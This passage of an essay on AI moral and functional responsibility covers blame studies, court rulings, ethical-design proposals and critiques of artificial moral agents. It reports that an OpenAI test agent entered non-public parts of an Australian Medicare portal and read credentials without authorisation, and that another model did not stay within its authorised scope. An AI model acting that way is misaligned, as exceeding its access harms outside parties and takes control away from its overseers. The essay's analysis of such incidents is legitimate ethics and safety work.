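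| 4 | Someone else's | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Their own | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

Participants always held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to participants' belief that the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague would. Differences in how much of a mind participants saw in the AI did not explain the effect.

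This is encouraging for anyone who fears that machines will become scapegoats, and the effect appeared in all four studies, though Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them. But it is not quite the evidence Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü need, because it shows only that an AI relieves an employee of less responsibility than a human colleague does. Testing whether an AI relieves her of any responsibility would require a comparison with an employee who made the same mistake alone.

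Adding another human seems to matter more. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines who people think caused a harm. In one experiment, the researchers added the AI's developer to the story. Judgements of the AI hardly changed, but participants gave the human user lower ratings, especially when the AI had a moderate amount of agency. So the user has an excuse when another person, the developer, can share the blame.

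People can also criticise a machine and a human together. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants explained what they thought of an AI that had behaved badly. Many also faulted its user for giving unclear instructions or not switching to another system, and others faulted the programmer. These comments show that blaming a machine needn't stop people from blaming humans, but they don't show how much more the participants would have blamed the humans if no machine had been involved.

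People are more likely to shift blame to a machine when they are judging themselves. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested this in three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. In the first, with 391 participants, some imagined they owned a self-driving Tesla, had chosen its "Assertive" mode, and learned it had hit a pedestrian. Others imagined the same about a person called Alex. On average, participants blamed themselves slightly less than the others blamed Alex (−32.6 against −36.0 on a scale from −50 to 50, where negative numbers meant blame). Participants also thought the car had slightly more agency when it was their own (3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale).

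In the second study, which had 587 participants, some imagined that they, or someone called Riley, had made a selfish choice after consulting Delphi, an AI that gives moral advice. The choice was to keep $8 of $10 and give a stranger $2. When Delphi had called this split ethical, participants rated themselves −11.6 and Riley −20.8. When Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly than Riley, with ratings of −18.2 and −12.9. Delphi's approval therefore made people more lenient toward themselves but not toward Riley.

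Dong and Bocian conclude that people hold AI morally responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's. This is stronger than their first study supports, because they measured the car's perceived agency instead of its responsibility, and participants thought Alex's car had nearly as much agency as their own car. In the third study, 281 participants judged a selfish choice more leniently when the person who made it shared their gender if Delphi had approved the choice, but not when no AI was involved. This result deserves less weight because the effect was small and the reported test results do not match the averages.

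Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took on more responsibility when they worked with an AI. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two papers make different comparisons. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, participants gave themselves less responsibility than they gave someone else in the same position, by about 8 points with an AI teammate and about 10 points with a human one. This means they used a human teammate as an excuse at least as much as an AI.

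This is a reason for the bank to be careful about who describes the agent's responsibilities. The managers who chose the agent are the most likely to overestimate how much of the blame it can bear, and they probably also write the rules.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

A company has already tried something similar. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the same website said the airline gave no such discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. When Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot had told him.

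In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt.

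One could say that the chatbot had functional responsibility for giving correct information and failed to do so. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü would add that this did not excuse the airline, and the tribunal's decision is consistent with that. But the tribunal did not need to assign any responsibility to the chatbot. It treated the chatbot much as it would have treated a page with a mistake on it.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable. They can also argue that another person was partly at fault, so a company could still shift some liability to a customer. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between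 developers and deployers in discrimination cases.

American law also has a rule that adds a subordinate's fault to what a superior owes. If an employee carelessly injures someone at work, the employer is normally liable for the employee's entire share. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer over the 60 per cent threshold at which it could have to pay all the damages.

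Nguyen and colleagues mention, without committing to the idea, that courts could treat an AI system like an employee. This would give functional responsibility a practical use. Telling mock jurors to leave the AI out led some of them to shift its share of responsibility to the victim. If a court instead let jurors assign the AI a share based on how badly it had done its job, and then charged that share to the company, the victim would not lose compensation. This is probably the best legal model for the claim that a machine's responsibility does not reduce people's responsibility. But a rule would make the claim true in that case, and the rule would concern money rather than moral blame.

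### The Medicare portal

Courts usually become involved when someone has lost money or been injured. In June 2026, somebody had to explain an AI agent's actions even though they had caused no obvious injury. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the agent had difficulty finding the figures on a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Without authorisation, it entered non-public parts of the portal, ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

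According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, the agent entered the portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by writing to a publicly available email address.

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also told the committee his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they had looked for technical staff to write to instead of ministers.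 He accepted that this was a mistake.

This was answerability in Shoemaker's sense, because the committee could ask for reasons and Kwon could give and withdraw them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify the organisations affected even when it had only partial information. The government is still considering whether the breach was against Australian law, so it is not yet known whether the company will face a legal penalty.

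Nobody at the hearing needed to hold the agent responsible. Kwon did suggest that Australian organisations should do more to protect their websites from AI agents. This is sensible security advice, but it also resembles how some of the mock jurors shifted blame from an AI to its victim.

On Porter's account, the investigation should begin with the people who approved the test and those who ran it, and ask whether the purpose justified the risk to outsiders. Under functional responsibility, investigators would also ask whether the agent, whose job was to find some figures, had instructions to use only public sources and to stop if those were not enough. If it ignored such instructions, engineers should examine its training. If it had none, the people who set the task left out something important. An agent with a duty to report its own breaches might also have alerted OpenAI in June. Kwon agreed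 that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency that runs Medicare.

OpenAI has since set up an alarm that goes off when a model in training misuses the internet. Kwon said that this had enabled the company to warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Such an alarm works whether or not anyone considers the agent responsible. Between August and 10 September, people at OpenAI knew about the breach and decided how long to wait and whom to tell, so no fact about the agent explains why the Australian government heard nothing in that period.

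## From responsibility to designing agents that act ethically

The alarm that OpenAI set up after the Medicare breach goes off once a model has already misused the internet. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü want engineers to build machines that would be less likely to misuse it in the first place. They conclude that future robots and software agents should have a built-in artificial morality, by which they mean an ability to behave in ways that people normally think require morality in a human. They call such machines ethical by design. The reasoning from responsibility to design goes roughly like this:

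1. An agent whose acts matter morally should have functional responsibility.
2. An agent can live up to a functional responsibility only if it has the ethical competence its job requires.
3. A job requires more ethical competence the more autonomy it gives the agent and the more its results matter to people.
4. Engineers should therefore build ethical competence into such agents, in proportion to their autonomy and use.

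The bank's old loan software only scored forms, so on this view it needed little competence beyond not counting an applicant's neighbourhood against her. The appeals agent reads letters, searches records and writes to people, so it has to recognise when an explanation deserves consideration, when a file is private and when to leave a decision to a loan officer.

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü think engineers will have to test and improve a robot over many versions, because some of its behaviour will emerge only in real use. Still, they want machines to behave like "ideal humans", just as people expect machines to calculate without human mistakes. The comparison is optimistic, because everyone can agree on what a correct sum is, but the bank's own staff may disagree about what a fair refusal is.

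### Machines that outrun their supervisors

Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues argue in their 2024 preprint that people often can neither predict what a learning system will do nor stop it in time. People therefore can't always keep all the moral judgement to themselves, so designers should teach these systems to act in line with human values.

If designers can't predict how a system will handle loans, they may not be able to predict how it will apply what they taught it about fairness. A fixed limit, such as a rule that no refusal goes out without a human signature, is far more predictable, but someone has to think of it in advance, so it may not cover situations that nobody foresaw. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to want both ethical competence and fixed limits, rather than to favour ethical competence.

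Speed is a better reason for building safeguards into the machine itself. Gianfranco Basti, a co-author of the preprint, contrasts the "slow responsibility" of conscious humans with the "fast responsiveness" of skilled machines that are not conscious. A trading system may place thousands of orders before its supervisor has read one, so any safeguard against bad orders has to work at the machine's speed. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues suggest adding AI systems that monitor other AI systems, automatic audits that keep pace with them, and a requirement that several systems agree on critical decisions. They borrow the idea from safety-critical engineering, where a backup takes over when a part fails. Backups help only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and three AI systems trained on the same records could all approve the same unfair refusal.

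The precautionary principle requires the makers of a risky technology to show that it is safe, which gives the bank's supplier a reason to act. But the supplier could satisfy the principle by selling a less autonomous product, or by selling none. An ethical component is also a new and uncertain technology, so its makers would have to show that it is safe too.

### Does the responsibility premise do any work?

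Engineers take great care over a car's brakes because brake failure can kill people, not because brakes have a functional responsibility to stop the car. A critic can argue that the risk of harm is likewise reason enough to build AI agents carefully, so the premise about responsibility is redundant.

Unpredictability, speed and precaution all fit this objection, because they are reasons to fear harm whether or not the machine is responsible for anything. Basti's contrast also fits, since he reserves "responsibility" for conscious humans and ascribes only responsiveness to machines. *Artificial Intelligence as a Moral Agent* gives the example of a cash machine that will not pay out more than the account holds. This prevents people from taking money that isn't theirs, but the machine's designers did all the moral thinking.

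The argument may also be circular. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü suggest that functional responsibility is an ability, though a very limited one by human standards. If they are right, saying that an agent should have it is close to saying that engineers should build it, so the premise contains most of the conclusion. If functional responsibility is instead a role that people assign, the argument isn't circular, but someone could decline to assign the role and still insist on careful design.

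The premise might still add something. Engineers can state what brakes must do as a stopping distance, but they can't specify fair treatment of applicants that way. Someone has to decide what the agent is for, which facts about an applicant should count, and what the agent should leave to others. These decisions define a role, which gives reviewers a standard for the agent's own work and can include duties such as reporting failures and handing over difficult cases.

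A critic will answer that engineers can put all of this in a specification, which is enough for the cases the specification covers. A smoke alarm beeps when its battery runs low, and nobody needs to ascribe a duty to it. But suppose the agent detects that its refusal letters give applicants only a telephone number, and that one applicant is deaf. If no rule mentions telephones, an agent that only follows a list of rules would send the letter, while one with the broader job of giving applicants a fair hearing would have a reason to stop and alert someone.

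An agent responsible for an aim therefore has to do more than one that is given a list of instructions. This responsibility also adds risk, because an agent that looks beyond its instructions for ways to serve its aim might conclude that a fair hearing requires opening the woman's medical file. So whoever defines the agent's role also has to define its limits.

Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026), in *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, show how much of this can be kept without a moral claim about the machine. They use "functional responsibility" in an explicitly amoral sense, for the causal contribution that each part of a system makes to an outcome. On their account, only conscious participants can be morally responsible. They call all the parts "users", including programs and data, and want investigators to be able to divide responsibility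 among several users, measure each one's contribution and trace every outcome to at least one user. If the credit service sends the wrong woman's record and the agent refuses a loan because of it, an investigator could trace the mistake from the letter back to the service, and then to the people who chose the service.

Because data can count as a user, an investigation could satisfy the tracing requirement by ending at a faulty data set, from which the woman can't demand an explanation. Investigators would still need a rule requiring them to continue the trace to a person. But the proposal defines roles and gives investigators a trail to follow while denying that AI systems have moral properties of their own. This supports the redundancy objection by suggesting that these benefits come from describing the roles well, not from making the machine morally responsible.

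### A trading system with two checks

As an example of ethical design, Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues present a proposal that Basti and Giuseppe Vitiello published in 2023. Basti and Vitiello point out that people are accountable for their decisions even though they can't fully inspect the brain processes behind them. They argue that an opaque machine could likewise be ethically accountable, provided that its learning process includes ethical constraints and it assesses its decisions ethically before it acts.

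A learning system adjusts itself to do as well as possible on some objective. For an ordinary trading system, the objective is profit. Basti and Vitiello would add clauses that the system must also satisfy, for instance about where the invested money comes from and where it goes. Instead of simply learning to find the trade *t* with the highest profit, the system learns to

maximise profit(*t*), subject to origin(*t*) and destination(*t*) both being acceptable.

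After the system has chosen a trade, a separate program called an ethical reasoner checks the choice. The reasoner contains explicit rules written in deontic logic, which extends ordinary logic to statements about obligation and permission, such as "the bank is obliged to carry out the order". Basti and Vitiello use a higher-order version, which can express general statements about properties and rules as well as about individual trades. Before the trade goes ahead, the reasoner derives from its rules whether the trade is permissible. People can inspect every step of this derivation, which they can't do with the learning system.

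Suppose the bank's trading system has three trades to choose from. The trades, profits and rules here are invented:

| Trade | Expected profit | Constraints from training | Ethical reasoner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invest money from a company under sanctions | €90,000 | Fails, because of the money's origin | Never receives it | Excluded |
| B: buy shares just before a client's large order for the same shares | €60,000 | Passes | Forbids it | Blocked |
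| C: buy government bonds | €40,000 | Passes | Permits it | Carried out |

Without any ethical design, the system would choose A. Its training has taught it to exclude A, so it proposes B, which is the most profitable trade left. One of the reasoner's rules forbids the bank to buy shares for itself when it knows that a client is about to buy a large number of them. The client's order will push the price up, and the bank would profit at the client's expense. In symbols, the rule and the relevant fact are

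for every trade *t*: if Ahead(*t*), then O(not *t*)

Ahead(B)

where Ahead(*t*) means that the trade gets in ahead of a client's order, and O means "it is obligatory that". It follows that O(not B), so the reasoner blocks the trade. If the designers let the system try again, it proposes C, and the bank gives up €50,000 of the profit it could have made from A.

The derivation accurately explains why the bank didn't make trade B, because that rule and that fact stopped it. This is an advantage over a language model's account of its own reasoning, which may omit whatever changed its answer. The derivation also shows that trade C was permissible, but not why the system chose it over hundreds of other permissible trades, since that choice took place inside the learning system.

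The reasoner's conclusions also depend on the information it receives. If the client's order is in another department's database, the reasoner has no record of it and permits trade B. Anyone who inspects the derivation will find no mistake in the logic.

The rules may not cover other cases at all. Suppose trade C involved selling a pension fund some bonds that the bank's analysts privately considered almost worthless. If nobody had written a rule against this, the reasoner would permit it. Constraints learned in training can miss cases too. A system that learned to avoid companies under sanctions might not recognise a sanctioned company that invests through three others.

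Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule obliges the bank to carry out clients' orders at once, another forbids any sale large enough to start a panic, and a client orders a sale that large. In standard deontic logic, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so these rules produce a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that every trade is obligatory. Logicians have developed systems that avoid this result, but the bank still has to decide which duty matters more.

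Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues acknowledge that principles conflict and circumstances change. They suggest letting systems update their ethical frameworks, with human overseers responsible for keeping them up to date. They note that people disagree about ethics, but cite a study of self-driving cars that found ethical criteria converging around the world. Agreement about cars may not extend to lending or trading, though. The more freely a reasoner can revise its rules, the less predictable it becomes, which removes much of the point of having explicit rules.

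Basti and Vitiello think passing such an ethical assessment is part of what makes a system an artificial moral agent. But the bank could install both checks for the same reason it limits withdrawals from a cash machine. The reasoner would also block trade B whether or not anyone considered it responsible.

### Agents that represent who is responsible

*Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) proposes that AI systems represent who is responsible for what. Such a system would have an ordinary decision-making unit, which evaluates actions by how well they serve the system's goals, and a second unit that reasons about the responsibilities of the system and of the people and machines around it. The second unit would cover both who has to complete a task and who is responsible for a failure that has already happened.

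An agent that works among people may need to represent who is responsible for what, though brakes don't. Suppose the appeals agent needs a file that only a loan officer may open. With this information, it can ask her for the file instead of searching old emails for a password. When something goes wrong, it can report the problem to whoever has the job of fixing it. The agent could do all this without being responsible for anything itself, just as a hospital's rota records which doctor is on call without being on call. This answers the redundancy objection better than the original premise does, because here responsibility is part of the information that a well-designed agent needs.

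Yazdanpanah and colleagues also want an agent to take account of how responsible it would be for the consequences of its actions, so that it acts more prudently. They give no formula, but a simple version of the idea would be

adjusted value = value for the goal − (probability of harm × degree of responsibility × cost of harm).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driverless taxi can save six minutes by driving past a school, and its designers value the time saved at 6 points. They count injuring a child as a loss of 10,000 points, and the chance of this on the school route is 1 in 1,000. If the taxi would be fully responsible for the injury, its degree of responsibility is 1, and it subtracts the full expected loss of 10 points. The school route then scores −4. A longer route without this risk scores 0, so the taxi takes the longer route.

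Now suppose a delivery van on the same street would share responsibility for any accident, which lowers the taxi's degree of responsibility to 1/2. The taxi then subtracts only 5 points, so the route past the school scores +1 and the taxi takes it, although the danger to the children is the same. An agent that tries to minimise its own responsibility has a reason to prefer situations in which others share it. Designers could avoid this by making the taxi count the whole harm when it scores routes, and using responsibility only to work out who should act and whom to inform.

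Yazdanpanah and colleagues say they are not arguing for making artefacts liable. So any penalty the taxi took into account would be a number from its designers, who could choose it to reflect the harm directly.

Conflicts between rules are as much of a problem here as they are for an ethical reasoner. In one example from Yazdanpanah and colleagues, a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital in an emergency. It can obey the speed limit and risk arriving too late, or break it and endanger others. The researchers follow philosophers who hold that someone is morally responsible for breaking a rule only if she could have avoided it. The car could have avoided breaking either rule, but only by breaking the other. They therefore want tools that offer several rankings of the rules, based on different moral theories, instead of a single official one, though someone would still have to choose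 a ranking before the car set off.

Their more modest proposal is to use formal methods to identify the minimum that driverless cars need to record for investigators to work out who caused a crash between them and who could have prevented it. Investigators would have to search large amounts of data after a crash, and storing every action and message would be wasteful. Identifying that minimum would be useful even if nobody ever ascribed responsibility to a car.

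### Safe machines that are not moral agents

Other critics reject the whole project of giving machines moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, define artificial moral agents as robots that reason about moral situations, beyond questions of safety, without direct human input. They examined the reasons supporters gave for building such robots and found none of them good enough. Engineers and users have always dealt with dangerous technology without making it reason about ethics. They add safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, or restrict where people use it, such as by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries.

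Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home can hurt the residents, so its trainers make sure it is gentle and reliable, but they don't expect it to reason about ethics. The AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the person who answers the phone makes the decision. People can also restrict what unpredictable machines do. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but this harms nobody because it can only play Go.

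This reveals a gap in Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's inference. If an agent has too little ethical competence for its autonomy, engineers can increase its competence or reduce its autonomy, but the inference includes only the first option. The bank might do better to let the agent draft letters and have loan officers decide which ones to send.

However, a machine is harder to restrict when people want it because it can do many things. AlphaGo loses nothing by being confined to a board game, but the appeals agent has to deal with whatever applicants write. A loan officer who must approve four hundred drafts a day may also stop reading them carefully. And van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics is more than safety. A letter that turns a woman down because of her postcode is unfair, but a guard or sensor like those on lawn mowers and lifts wouldn't detect that, so somebody or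 something has to assess the letter by a moral standard.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser detects alcohol and won't let it start. They use the case to show how hard it is to determine what a machine should do. But the breathalyser is also the sort of simple safety feature they recommend elsewhere, and it traps her because it responds only to alcohol. A more capable device might recognise the emergency, but a drunk driver might also fool it by inventing one, so the example doesn't settle which design is better.

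Part of the dispute is about what to call a moral agent. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), replying on behalf of machine ethics, apply the term both to machines designed to behave ethically and to machines designed to avoid unethical consequences. By this definition, a lift door with a sensor could qualify. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think calling a robot "moral" is harmful because it encourages people to believe that the robot cares about them. They would call it "safe" instead, and they proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Language models that can discuss moral problems are now in everyday use, so it is too late to keep such products off the market, but companies could still stop describing them as moral agents.

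Riesen (2025), whom Di Stasio and colleagues quote with approval, argues that there is little evidence that safe AI requires artificial moral agents, and that there are strong moral reasons not to create them. Riesen also rejects the assumption that a machine's autonomy grows only at the expense of human control. Philosophers tend to think of autonomy as a single scale with human moral autonomy at the top, but an aircraft can land itself while the pilots remain able to take over. If Riesen is right, greater autonomy alone doesn't show that a machine needs more ethical competence. One would also have to show that people can no longer control it well enough. The argument from speed may show this for trading, though a stock exchange can halt trading automatically, without moral reasoning, when prices move too fast.

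There are reasons for caution even if the machines work well. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose their own moral skills. Loan officers who see few appeals, for instance, would get little practice in recognising unfair decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also note that people might think a machine with moral reasoning deserved rights. This worry is weaker for functional responsibility, which involves no claim that the machine is conscious.

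Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, gives a reason to limit even successful moral machines. Artificial moral agents without consciousness would differ from human ones in their moral status and their lack of feeling. Semler argues that, because relationships and responsibility are important, these differences give people grounds to require humans to make certain decisions. How to make amends to the woman at the bank may be one such decision, since she could reasonably want this to come from someone who can regret what happened. If so, some decisions should stay with people, no matter how ethically competent engineers can make a machine.

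### What developers ask of language models

Developers already write documents that set out how their language models should behave. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude. This is close to the view of Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü, who want machines to have responsibilities without relieving their makers of any. OpenAI emphasized limits more in the September 2025 version of its Model Spec. That version required a model working on its own to stay within an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask.

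A developer can tell a model to take responsibility or just tell it what it may do. Neither instruction is evidence that the model is morally responsible or that it will comply. Developers have to train models to follow such instructions and then test whether the training carries over to new situations.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) studied this with a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They used moral dilemmas on which people disagree. In one, the model must choose whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who can't fight now but will soon be able to again. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, worked out what three moral theories would recommend in each case. Utilitarianism recommends the act with the best outcome, deontology recommends acting on one's duties and never doing certain things, and virtue ethics recommends what a person of good character would do. In the soldier's case, only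 utilitarianism recommended killing him.

An and Du trained a separate version of the small model on each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. A version gained 3 points for choosing an action that its theory recommended, lost 1 for choosing another action and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory. They then tested it on 50 new dilemmas without mentioning any theory:

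| Theory | Score before this training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 (no improvement) |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and show how strongly the model favoured one theory over the other two, so 0.964 doesn't mean it followed utilitarianism in 96.4 per cent of cases. An and Du also picked the best score each version reached on the test dilemmas, which makes the results look somewhat better than a single test at the end of training would have. The deontological version scored best halfway through training and then got worse.

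The experiment still suggests that training can give a model a moral rule that it applies to unfamiliar cases, which is part of designing an ethical agent. It doesn't help designers choose a rule, since the same method made one version utilitarian and another deontological. It also tested only choices between two written options. A model might choose the option that respects a limit in a written question, but ignore a similar limit after hours of work on a difficult task.

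OpenAI had trouble with limits of this kind in a much more capable model. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü could say that the model had too little ethical competence for its autonomy. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that its developers should restrict where people use it. Both views support OpenAI's decision not to release it, but the first suggests training the model until it respects its limits, while the second suggests surrounding it with barriers that work even when it doesn't.

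Barriers are the better protection when designers can specify in advance what an agent must not touch. If the bank's agent has no access to medical records, it is much less likely to open the woman's file, however it interprets its job. Very capable agents may get past barriers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, so training matters too. Restricting access also doesn't control how an agent uses the records it is allowed to see. The bank's agent could still write the woman an unfair letter using only her application.
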